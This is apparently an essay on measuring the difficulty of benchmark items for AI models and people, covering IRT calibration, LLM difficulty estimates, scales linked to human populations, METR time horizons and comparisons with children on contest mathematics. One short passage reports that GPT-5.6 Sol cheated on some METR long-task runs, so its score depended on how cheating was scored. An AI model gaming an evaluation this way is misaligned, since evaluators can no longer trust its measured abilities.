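Suppose a study sets the average ability of its pool of models at 0, and the average model has an even chance of solving a puzzle. The puzzle's difficulty is then also 0. A year later, researchers repeat the study with new models whose average ability is two units higher, and again set the average at 0. The average model now solves the puzzle 88% of the time, so the puzzle's difficulty is −2, although the puzzle hasn't changed. If every item's difficulty shifts by the same two units, the researchers can correct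 for it by keeping some of the old models in the new pool. Models are better suited to this than children, because researchers can retest an open model from 2024 unchanged, while a second-grader tested that year has since moved up two grades.

Usually, though, the items don't all change in difficulty together. If models improved as fast as they did on ARC-AGI-2, but on only one kind of puzzle, that would reorder a mixed set of items ranked by difficulty. The testing method can also affect an item's difficulty, as happened with the ARC-AGI-3 game cd82 when OpenAI changed two settings.

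In an extreme case from the MMLU results, 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics items had a discrimination of zero. That would normally suggest bad questions, but the leaderboard recorded the probability of each option straight after the question, without letting the model work anything out. Few people could do much high-school mathematics under those conditions either. The items would probably separate models much better if they could reason first, although the strongest current models might then solve nearly all of them.

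A benchmark paper that reports difficulty values derived from models should list the models, the date and the settings. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that future models will need their own calibration.

### Whether models find the same items hard as people

Difficulty values from models could still replace human ones if both ranked items in roughly the same order. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, on four exams with difficulty values from real students: the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a Cambridge test of English reading, and the two halves of the SAT, the American college admission test. They fitted a Rasch model to the models' answers and compared the resulting order of item difficulty with the human order.

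| Exam | Items | Correlation with human difficulty | Items that at least 90% of models solved | The same, among the hardest third for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

All four correlations are weak. Li and colleagues attribute much of this to items that are too easy for the models. In the Rasch model, an item's difficulty depends only on how many models solved it, so three-quarters of the medical questions share just three values (19, 20 or 21 models correct). But this can't be the whole explanation, because a correlation of about 0.75 would still be possible even if all those questions had exactly the same value, and the actual figure is 0.13. The last two columns suggest another cause. Of the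 medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were solved by nearly all the models, compared with 76% for the whole exam. What makes a medical question hard for a student seems to have almost nothing to do with what makes it hard for a model, whereas on the SAT the two are at least related.

Models rarely failed items that people found easy. On every exam, at most 1.3% of the easiest third of items were answered incorrectly by more than half the models. All four exams consist of text, so this result doesn't apply to picture puzzles like those in SMART-101.

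Model and student results matched much more closely on a final programming exam at Peking University. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids*, gave the exam's eight problems to ten models and compared their results with those of the 120 students who took it. The models submitted their programs to the same automatic judge as the students and could correct them a limited number of times.

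| Level intended by the teacher | Models that solved it | Difficulty index from the models | Students who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100% | 0.044 | 95.8% |
| Basic | 100% | 0.093 | 88.3% |
| Medium | 100% | 0.057 | 83.3% |
| Medium | 100% | 0.045 | 79.2% |
| Harder | 100% | 0.120 | 25.0% |
| Medium-hard | 90% | 0.176 | 5.0% |
| Hard | 90% | 0.273 | 1.7% |
| Extremely hard | 10% | 0.682 | 0.0% |

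The rank correlation between the two solve rates is 0.866. That is the highest value possible with five problems tied at 100% and two at 90%, so the models and the students never rank two problems in opposite orders. But the models' ranking is very coarse, since it treats a problem that 96% of students solved and one that 25% solved as equally easy. A Rasch fit has the same limitation and can't assign a finite difficulty to the five problems that every model solved.

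To separate tied problems, Yan and colleagues combined the solve rate with the effort the models needed:

index = 0.6 × share of models that failed + 0.2 × (attempts ÷ 5) + 0.2 × (running time ÷ time limit)

Attempts and running time are averages over the models that succeeded, and each of the two ratios is capped at 1. The two problems that 90% of models solved score 0.176 and 0.273, and they differ mainly because the programs for the second ran close to the time limit. The index correlates at −0.905 with the students' solve rates. If nearly all of a benchmark's items are too easy for current models, measuring effort may be the only way to rank the items by difficulty from the models' results. But eight problems from one course are a small sample, and Yan and colleagues compared the models' own solving with that of students only on this exam.

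### Asking a model to predict human difficulty

Li and colleagues also tested the second substitute by showing each model an item with its correct answer and asking how difficult it was. The models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with the students' results, ranging from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. Li and colleagues conclude that models' actual answers match human difficulty even worse than these estimates do. That is true when the answers are compared with the better models' estimates. On average, though, the pooled answers of 21 models also had a correlation of 0.28, so they matched human difficulty about as well as one typical model's estimates.

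Stronger models weren't reliably better at estimating how hard items are for students. GPT-4.1 had the highest average correlation, 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 had only 0.34. The estimates mostly fell in a narrow range at the easy end, so the models overestimated how well the students would do. The models also agreed more with one another than with the students' results, and the stronger models agreed with one another especially closely. Bejar's four experts showed the same pattern. Several models rating an item as easy is therefore only slightly better evidence than one model doing so.

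Li and colleagues tried to improve the estimates by asking models to take the point of view of a weak, an average or a strong student. Any one of these prompts could make the estimates better or worse. Averaging the estimates from all the prompts, including the one that mentioned no student, raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47 and the average for all models from 0.28 to 0.35. The researchers think the averaging simply removed noise, as asking the same person several times might.

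The researchers have good reason to doubt that the models imitated students. When they told the models to take the exams as weak students, accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score in SAT mathematics fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, and GPT-4o's score on the medical exam rose from 95.2% to 96.0%, which is too high for a weak student. The prompts gave no examples of real students' mistakes, and the researchers didn't train any model on student answers, so better imitations may be possible. Whether models can imitate weak students matters for methods like the one in *Take Out Your Calculators*, which has language models play a classroom of students at four skill levels and then fits an IRT model to their answers. That paper compares the result with real NAEP data, and a simulated classroom would be hard to trust without such a comparison.

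The models' difficulty estimates cannot replace testing the models either. When a model got one item wrong and another right, it gave the item it got wrong a higher difficulty estimate only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

Yan and colleagues had far more success with estimates. A single model, labelled GPT-5.6 Sol by the outside service they used, read each programming problem with a reference solution and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5:

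| Sample | Problems | Rank correlation with students' solve rates |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven classes' final exams in data structures and algorithms | 79 | −0.871 |
| Four final exams by one teacher in the same subject | 26 | −0.829 |
| Sixteen final exams in introductory computing, 2008 to 2025 | 106 | −0.552 |

The correlations are negative because problems with higher ratings should have lower solve rates. In the first sample, the average solve rate was 88% for problems rated 1, then fell to 60%, 21%, 7% and 6% as the rating rose. The first two samples aren't independent, since both include the eight problems from the exam that the ten models took.

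Several differences could explain why these ratings did so much better than the estimates in Li and colleagues' study. The model was newer. A reference program also shows much of what makes a programming problem hard, such as the algorithm it needs, while the correct answer to a medical question doesn't show why students miss it. Finally, the programming problems ranged from ones nearly everyone solved to ones nobody solved, which makes them easier to rank. The weaker result in the introductory course fits this last explanation, because its problems were mostly easy.

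Across that course's 16 exams, the correlation between an exam's average rating and the students' average result was close to zero. Yan and colleagues attribute this to differences between the groups of students, which mattered more than differences between the exams. A rating based only on the problems can't account for one year's class being stronger than another's.

Even the best of these results leaves a lot of error in the estimate for a single problem. Yan and colleagues' figures for the 79 problems imply that a solve rate predicted from the rating would typically be off by about 18 percentage points, roughly the same error as testing the problem on seven or eight students. A rating is much cheaper, so it may well be worth having, but it is no more precise than the smallest human trials. It can also change from one run to the next. Of 13 sets of identical problems in the introductory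 sample, five received ratings that differed by one level.

### When a substitute is good enough

Difficulty values estimated from models' answers are useful for questions about models, such as which items to drop because every system solves them, which short test gives the same ranking as a long one, or whether a new benchmark leaves room for improvement. The models used for the estimates should resemble the systems that the benchmark will compare and cover a good range of ability. People still need to read the items that the analysis flags. A low ceiling or negative discrimination may mean that the answer key is wrong, or that the best models share a weakness, which deleting the item would hide.

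These values can't support a statement such as "this puzzle is as hard as a typical second-grade puzzle". The correlations of 0.13 to 0.39 are far too low. Even the perfectly consistent order on the programming exam doesn't show how hard the problems are for students, since all ten models solved a problem that three-quarters of the students failed.

Predictions of human difficulty are most useful before any people have taken the test. A designer with 500 draft puzzles can use these predictions to choose a set of varying difficulty for a trial. For SMART-101, a model could compare each of the 200,000 generated versions with its original and pick out those that seem much easier or harder. The designer could then spend a small budget on testing those with children, plus a few random ones to see what the model had missed.

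A paper that reports such predictions as difficulty values needs a human trial from the same population, but the trial can be fairly small. Thirty puzzles are enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.3. Testing each puzzle on a hundred children would keep the error in its solve rate to about five percentage points, and the same hundred children could answer all 30 in two sittings. The designer should choose puzzles at random from each predicted level, because a trial with only the easiest and hardest puzzles would make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

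The trial also shows what percentage of those children solve the puzzles at each predicted level. A rating of 3 corresponded to a solve rate of about 21% in the Peking University exams, but it could correspond to 60% somewhere else. If the designer later changes the model, the prompt or the age group, the old trial doesn't validate the new predictions, and the designer needs to test some of the puzzles on children again.

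## Placing different tests on one human scale

If 70% of seven-year-old contest entrants solve one puzzle and 70% of a national sample of 15-year-olds solve another, the second puzzle is harder, but the solve rates don't show by how much. A benchmark designer who takes items from both tests needs to know how large the difference is. So does anyone who wants to say that an AI system has reached a higher human level in arithmetic than in reading.

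Psychometricians measure the difference by *linking* the tests, which means putting results from different tests or groups on one scale. Linking, like fitting an IRT model, normally requires the tests to share some items or some test takers.

### Linking through shared items or people

In this invented example, both groups also answer three extra items:

| Shared item | Solve rate, age 7 | Solve rate, age 15 | Gap in logits |
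|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 84% | 2.1 |
| B | 27% | 72% | 1.9 |
| C | 18% | 62% | 2.0 |

The gaps average 2.0, so the 15-year-olds are about 2.0 logits more able than the seven-year-olds, if we treat everyone in a group as equally able. In the Rasch model, an item that 70% of a group solves lies 0.85 logits below the group's ability. The 15-year-olds' puzzle is therefore 2.0 − 0.85 = 1.15 logits above the seven-year-olds' ability, and about 24% of the seven-year-olds would solve it. About 95% of the 15-year-olds would solve the seven-year-olds' puzzle.

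One unsuitable shared item can distort the link. If a fourth item requires long division, perhaps 2% of the younger children and 85% of the older ones solve it, a gap of 5.6 logits. Including it raises the average gap to 2.9 logits and lowers the estimate for the seven-year-olds from 24% to 11%. The item mainly measures whether a child has learned long division, so an analyst should drop it before linking.

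It is hard to find items that suit two groups far apart in age, because the older group solves nearly everything that the younger group can attempt. Test-makers can instead link the two groups through the ages in between. The Kangaroo contest's shared papers and repeated problems would provide items for these links. But errors accumulate with each link. If four links each have an independent standard error of 0.1 logits, the standard error of the whole chain is 0.2 logits.

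The other method gives both tests to the same people. If a few hundred 11-year-olds try both puzzles and solve one 86% of the time and the other 46%, the puzzles are again 2.0 logits apart. Half the children should take the tests in the opposite order, or tiredness will make the second test look harder.

Benchmark designers who collect items from public sources usually have neither kind of overlap. Romero and colleagues try to do without overlap by using language models to estimate how everyone in the world would do on each item.

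### A scale for the world population

The researchers started with tests that have a published solve rate for each item:

| Source | Test-takers | Items used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009, a school survey | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Fourth- and eighth-graders | 300 |
| ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests | Mostly students and other young adults | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a health study | British adults aged 40 to 69 | 13 |
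| ReliabilityBench, an AI benchmark | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

They left out items that need a picture, so most of the SMART-101 puzzles couldn't go on this scale.

Next, a language model rated the demands of each item using ADeLe, a set of rubrics from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The rubrics cover 18 kinds of demand, such as quantitative reasoning, attention, and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each rating runs from 0 (negligible) to 5 or more. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version of ADeLe covers 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, for a total of almost 290,000 ratings. These ratings describe what an item requires, but not how many people can answer it correctly.

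In the third step, a language model estimates that number. For example, one PISA item gives a formula connecting a man's steps per minute with the length of his pace, and students must work out how fast he walks if his pace is 0.80 metres. Only 19% of the students solved it. The model receives the item, this solve rate and a description of the students, and estimates what percentage of randomly chosen people worldwide would solve the item, taking into account age, schooling, forgetting, health and similar factors. Romero and colleagues used five models and 27 wordings of the prompt.

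Finally, they convert the estimated share of humanity, p, into a difficulty level:

L = −log_B(p)

B is the base of the logarithm, and each additional level divides the solve rate by B. With base 10, 10% of people solve an item at level 1 and 1% solve one at level 2. An item that 5% solve is at level 1.30 with base 10 and at 1.84 with base 5.1, so a level means little without its base. (The original ADeLe rule of thumb also adds half a level, which would put the same item at 1.80 with base 10. The paper uses both versions in different places.)

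The logarithm spreads out the hard items and squeezes the easy ones together. With base 10, every item that at least half of humanity can solve lies between 0 and 0.30. This scale is reasonable for comparing experts with AI systems, but it would barely separate puzzles written for second-graders.

There is also little human data at the top of the scale. Blind guessing alone would put a five-option item at level 0.70. Multiple-choice items, which include all the ICAR and UK Biobank items, therefore can't measure difficulty at level 2 or 3 unless someone corrects for guessing. At level 5, one person in 100,000 succeeds, which would be only about four of PISA's more than 400,000 students.

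### How well the estimates work

Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity on these items, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on an easier problem. They gave a model the solve rate of one subgroup, such as the test-takers from one country, and asked it to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. The natural comparison is to use the subgroup's rate unadjusted.

| Test and method | Mean error | Correlation with true rates |
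|---|---|---|
| ICAR, no adjustment | 0.068 | 0.95 |
| ICAR, five models | 0.030 to 0.043 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| TIMSS, no adjustment | 0.129 | 0.83 |
| TIMSS, five models | 0.121 to 0.164 | 0.53 to 0.71 |

On ICAR, every model reduced the error, and the best cut it by more than half. On TIMSS, only two of the five models reduced the error, and all five ranked the items by difficulty less accurately than the subgroup's unadjusted results did. Romero and colleagues expect better models to close this gap, and the five they used are no longer the strongest available. But their conclusion that the method preserves the ranking of human solve rates fits ICAR much better than TIMSS.

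Even the ICAR result is weak evidence about the world population, because the subgroup's members were also part of the full group and everyone had taken the same test. Extrapolating from 15-year-olds in school to all of humanity is a much bigger step, and the models' estimates for it differ.

The researchers compared each model's world estimates with the original test-takers' solve rates. Some difference is expected, because a population that includes infants and people with dementia should do worse than students. But on TIMSS, DeepSeek V3.1's estimates differed from the students' rates by an average of 9 percentage points, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45. If 60% of students solve an item, a drop of 9 points puts it at level 0.29 and a drop of 44 puts it at 0.80. The models can't all be right, although each average comes from only 57 estimates.

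Romero and colleagues defend a somewhat arbitrary reference by comparing it to the metre, which its inventors derived from an imperfect estimate of the Earth's shape. A scale can work if everyone agrees on it, and any group of people or machines can then be placed on it. This is a good reply to the objection that infants shouldn't count. If a ninth of the population can't read at all, every written item moves up by the same 0.05 levels. The comparison with the metre doesn't resolve the disagreement between models, though, because two laboratories using different language models would get units of different sizes.

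#### Levels that differ between abilities

ADeLe's original rule of thumb used base 10 for every ability. To check this, the researchers took the items for which a given ability had the highest rating, averaged their estimated difficulty at each level, and fitted a line through the averages. The line's slope gives the best-fitting base.

| Ability or demand | Fitted base | Fall in solve rate from level 1 to level 3 |
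|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the item takes) | 31.95 | About 1,000-fold |
| Attention | 17.19 | About 300-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.70 | 45-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 26-fold |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | 3-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 1.6-fold |

An AI system at level 3 in knowledge and level 3 in quantitative reasoning has therefore not reached the same human standard in both. As the scales were first defined, levels can be compared only within one ability, if at all.

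Changing the base fixes only part of the problem. With base 1.26, a spatial item that 5% of people solve would be at level 13, on a rubric that stops at about 5. The fitted lines also start at different heights, which changing the base doesn't correct. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and the one for social reasoning slopes the wrong way, probably because there were so few hard items. Romero and colleagues suggest rewriting some rubrics, which seems better than relying on the fitted bases.

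#### The bias of the bridge

Because language models supply the connection between the tests, any error in their estimates of human performance carries into the scale. In the TIMSS data, for example, the models' estimates correlated with the real results at about 0.59 for a group of countries that includes the United States, England and Australia, but at only about 0.02 for a group that includes Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. The average errors were nearly the same (0.138 and 0.151), so the estimates were about as close to typical solve rates in both groups, but in the second group they gave almost no information about which items were harder.

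Romero and colleagues take this as evidence that the method gets worse predictably with cultural distance. That may be true, but the scale is meant to correct for samples that are mostly Western and educated, and most people live in places where that correction has to be large. Averaging several models wouldn't remove a bias they share, such as the tendency to overestimate students.

For now, a benchmark paper that gives world-population levels should show next to each level the original solve rate and the group it came from. If the designer can get a few hundred people to try items from both tests, their results are a more trustworthy way to link the tests than the language models' estimate.

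### Human working time as a scale

A different approach measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses it for software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's *time horizon* as the time a person needs for tasks that the system is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, and the system is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

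METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one and four hours give two hours. METR's original method, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it, fits a curve to each system's results:

log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(t)

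P is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β describe the system. If t is in minutes, α = 6 and β = 1, the 50% horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. The formula is an item response model in which human time replaces difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite the Lexile Framework for reading as an earlier example of tying ability to an outside unit.

Human working time is an easy unit to understand, but it depends on who does the work. Second-graders get about three minutes per question in the Kangaroo contest, and the ARC-AGI-2 volunteers took a median of 2.3 minutes per grid, but these problems are not equally hard. METR's professionals have about five years' experience but don't know the project, so a two-hour METR task is two hours of work for a new hire and less for someone who knows the code.

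The human times are also less reliable than they appear. About four people attempt a typical task. In the version METR introduced in January 2026, 29% of the 228 tasks use an expert's estimate instead of measured times. That share is higher for long tasks, where METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise them by 28% to 47%. The horizon's doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis.

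The remaining worry is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. This linking problem would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could also affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

#### What the horizons show

METR's first results, from March 2025, showed the time horizon of the best systems doubling about every seven months since 2019. With the January 2026 tasks, it doubled every 131 days from 2023 on. Estimates for individual models changed much more. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise.

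| System | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours, or more than 270 | Depends on the treatment of cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Measured with a newer set of tasks |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally because the system could do nearly everything in the test. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks.

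METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's long-task score depended heavily on how METR detected and treated runs in which the model cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the lower score counts cheating as failure and the higher one counts it as success.

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

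Results were weaker on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, the researchers found none of them useful. A horizon of one week on software tasks therefore doesn't carry over to other work that takes a person a week. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

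#### Human time and machine difficulty

Human completion time can rank tasks well overall but fail over part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it does for most task lengths, but that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

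Tasks that take people a similar amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for one AI system. METR reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) work in the opposite direction, from machine results to human time. They fitted a two-parameter IRT model to AI systems' results on METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks. The AI systems are the shared test-takers, which puts all the tasks on one scale of machine difficulty. To convert difficulty into human time, they fitted a line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. Each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26, and the line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time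 on those tasks.

The researchers could then estimate human times for the other benchmarks without timing anyone. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and double the time of the first human solver. When GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro estimated the times from the task descriptions, their estimates were consistently too high. However, the 92.3% figure may be based on as few as 13 tasks, and Liu and colleagues left out every challenge that no AI system had solved.

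BRIDGE also puts the doubling time at about six months, close to METR's original seven. The horizons themselves agree less well. Its best system, Claude Opus 4.5, reaches roughly two hours, against METR's 5.3. (Liu and colleagues used results from a medium setting, which may explain part of the gap.)

The way BRIDGE links the tests leads to two weaknesses. First, only about half a dozen of the listed systems had results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. None had results on both METR's tasks and GDPval, a set of office tasks, so the times for GDPval depend on indirect links through other benchmarks. Second, the estimates for SWE-bench Verified centre on about 4 to 15 minutes, which is inside the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where a task's difficulty for machines reveals very little about how long it takes people. BRIDGE did put SWE-bench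 Verified's broad time categories in the right order, so it is more useful for separating short tasks from long ones than for timing a single task.

A bigger problem is that BRIDGE treats tasks that are hard for AI systems as slow for people. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.5% on games that people had at most 30 minutes to play. A scale fitted to AI results at that time would have rated many of those games as taking a person hours or days.

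## Comparing the problems people and models get wrong

Anyone who uses children's solve rates to set the difficulty of an AI benchmark assumes that problems that are harder for children are generally harder for models too. Researchers can check this by giving a model the same problems and correlating its results with the children's solve rates.

Studies of this kind have found anything from no significant correlation to high correlations on nearly every task. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how many problems they used and how precisely they measured the models.

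### Twenty-three SMART-101 puzzles

For SMART-101, Cherian and colleagues took the 23 puzzles for which they had contest results and compared children's solve rates with a neural network's results on generated versions of the same puzzles. They scored the network in two ways. One score counts only exactly correct answers. The other treats the closest of the five options as the network's choice, so a network that answers 8 when the correct option is 9 can still get credit.

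The correlations with children's solve rates ranged from 0.06 to 0.33, depending partly on the scoring method. For first-graders on all 23 puzzles, the correlation was 0.29 when scored by exact answers and 0.12 when scored by the closest option.

Twenty-three puzzles are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A measured value of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.13 to 0.63. The researchers would have needed about 85 puzzles to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30. They noted higher correlations for one-step puzzles than for longer ones, but with 14 puzzles in one group and 9 in the other, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

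The network's training also makes its results hard to interpret. It solved nearly 100% of the versions of five puzzles but none of the versions of a code-breaking puzzle, which requires every symbol in a sequence to be right. These scores partly reflect how easy a puzzle is to learn from the nearly 1,600 versions in the training data, whereas a child in the contest sees it once. Still, the network, like the children, did better on one-step puzzles, averaging 43% on them and 34% on the others.

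### SMART-840: whole contest papers

Cherian and colleagues used far more problems in their 2024 study. Their dataset, SMART-840, contains all 840 problems from the Math Kangaroo tests of 2020 to 2024, for grades 1 to 12. Nearly 30,000 children a year took these tests, although fewer than 1,000 did so in each of the highest grades.

The children averaged 64.2%, GPT-4o 42.4% and Gemini Pro 31.7%, and random guessing would give about 20%. Claude-3 Sonnet did best of the models. The paper gives its mean as 49.7%, but that is its score on the last of the six grade levels, and its scores on all six average 46.6%. These models are long out of date, so the gap in accuracy is only of historical interest. The comparison of individual problems is still worth studying because other researchers have repeated both its method and its conclusion.

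Across age groups, the models' order was the reverse of what one would expect from people. GPT-4o scored 41.6% on the papers for grades 1 and 2 and 50% on those for grades 11 and 12. Gemini Pro went from 25.8% to 41.3%. Any twelfth-grader would find the first-grade paper much easier than their own. (The papers for young children contain more pictures, which these models handled badly.)

Children's solve rates from different papers describe different children, so the item-by-item comparison has to stay within one grade. For each grade, the researchers correlated the answers of GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and a Claude-3 model, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, with five properties of the problems:

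| Property of the problem | What a positive correlation means | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Children's solve rate | The model does better on problems that children find easier | −0.09 to 0.27 |
| Discrimination index | It does better on problems that separate strong children from weak ones | −0.25 to 0.17 |
| Setters' points, reversed | It does better on problems that the setters thought easier | −0.10 to 0.30 |
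| Entropy of the children's answers | It does better when the children's answers are more scattered | −0.26 to 0.10 |
| Time the children took | It does better on problems that took children longer | −0.27 to 0.14 |

Cherian and colleagues concluded that there was no significant correlation between how difficult problems are for children and how difficult they are for AI models, and they called the negative values surprising. It helps to compare those values with the ones that perfect agreement between the models and the children would produce before accepting this conclusion.

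### What perfect agreement would look like

If a model's chance of solving each problem exactly matched the children's solve rate, it would still fail 36% of the time on a problem that 64% of children solve. A single attempt is recorded as a 1 or a 0, so chance weakens the correlation between the model's results and the children's solve rates.

Let m be the average solve rate and s the standard deviation of the solve rates across problems. The covariance between the solve rates and the model's answers is s², because the luck averages out. Dividing by the two standard deviations, s for the solve rates and √(m(1 − m)) for the answers, gives

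r = s ÷ √(m(1 − m))

With m = 0.64 and an assumed s of 0.18, r is 0.18 ÷ 0.48 = 0.375. Most readers would call that correlation weak, even though every problem is exactly as hard for this model as it is for the children.

Some models could have a correlation above 0.375. A model that always solved the easiest 64% of the problems and always failed the rest would have a correlation of about 0.78, assuming that the solve rates follow a bell curve, because luck would play no part in its results. But 0.375 is a fair standard for a model that is as erratic as a typical child.

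Averaging several independent answers to each problem removes much of the luck. With k answers per problem, the formula becomes

r = s ÷ √(s² + (m(1 − m) − s²) ÷ k)

| Answers averaged per problem | Correlation under perfect agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

The answers can come from repeated runs of one model or from many different models. Repeated runs are better for learning about that model, as long as its answers vary from run to run.

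### A second look at SMART-840

Each grade in SMART-840 has 120 or 150 problems. A correlation is significant at the usual 5% level if it reaches about 0.18 with 120 problems or 0.16 with 150. Of the 36 correlations with children's solve rates (three models in twelve grades), at least 11 are significant, all of them positive. Chance alone would produce about two, positive or negative.

The 36 values aren't independent, because two grades take each paper and both are compared with the same model answers. A more careful test uses only the lower grade for each paper and averages the values over the six grade levels, weighted by the number of problems. This gives 0.12 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for Gemini Pro and 0.14 for the Claude model, each more than three standard errors above zero. "No significant correlation" is therefore wrong as a statistical claim.

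The correlation of 0.12 is still small, about a third of the 0.375 that perfect agreement would give. It means that GPT-4o's solve rate was about 6 percentage points above its average on problems one standard deviation easier than usual for children, and about 6 points below it on problems one standard deviation harder. The children's results would therefore help a designer only slightly in predicting which individual problems GPT-4o would solve.

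The entropy result also seems to support agreement, although Cherian and colleagues took it to mean that the problems that confused children didn't confuse the models. Entropy is zero when all the children choose the same option and highest when they split evenly among the five, so it is usually high for difficult problems. Because a correct answer counts as 1, the negative correlations with entropy mean that the models were wrong more often on those problems. These correlations are also close in size to the ones with solve rate, but opposite in sign. Gemini Pro, for example, has correlations of 0.23 and 0.27 with the solve rates in grades 1 and 2, and −0.26 with entropy.

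The same issue probably affects the result for time. The researchers labelled the slower half of the problems "hard" and concluded from the negative correlations that problems that took children longer were easier for models. If "hard" was coded as the higher number, as the label suggests, the negative correlations mean that models did slightly worse on those problems.

The correlations with discrimination were negative in 30 of 36 cases. Cherian and colleagues suggest that the models mainly solved problems whose answers they could pick out without much reasoning. That may be right, but the negative correlations could also have a simpler explanation. A problem that nearly every child solves can't have a high discrimination index, so any model that does a little better on the children's easiest problems will also tend to do better on problems with low discrimination.

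The points that setters gave each problem were least useful for predicting the models' answers on problems for young children. Their correlations with those answers were between −0.10 and 0.05 in grades 1 to 6, but between 0.13 and 0.30 for all three models in grades 9 to 12. In grades 1 and 2, from which SMART-101 takes its puzzles, measured solve rates correlated more strongly with the models' answers than the points did, at 0.11 to 0.27.

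### M3Kang: many children, few problems

*M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with the Catalan version of the contest. Its full dataset has 1,747 problems, translated into up to 108 languages. On the English version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet 67.1% and GPT-4o 43.7%.

For the 2024 contest, the Catalan mathematical society supplied results on 114 problems from more than 68,000 participants aged 10 to 18. Wrong answers cost points in this contest, so many participants leave questions blank, whereas the researchers told the models always to choose an option. To make the scores comparable, they gave participants a fifth of a correct answer for each blank. The models' percentile ranks among the participants, using the English version, were:

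| Model | Level 0 (youngest) | Level 3 | Level 7 (oldest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.4 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| Kimi-Thinking-2506 | 47.3 | 96.9 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 93.6 | 61.8 |

All four models ranked lowest against the youngest participants, consistent with the SMART-840 results. The pattern across age groups therefore doesn't depend on the American contest or on one generation of models.

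Within each level, the correlations between participants' solve rates and model accuracy ranged from −0.57 to 0.92. Torres-Camps and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the trends in SMART-840 or explain the trends in their own results. They still conclude, like Cherian and colleagues, that the abilities of models and young students are not significantly correlated.

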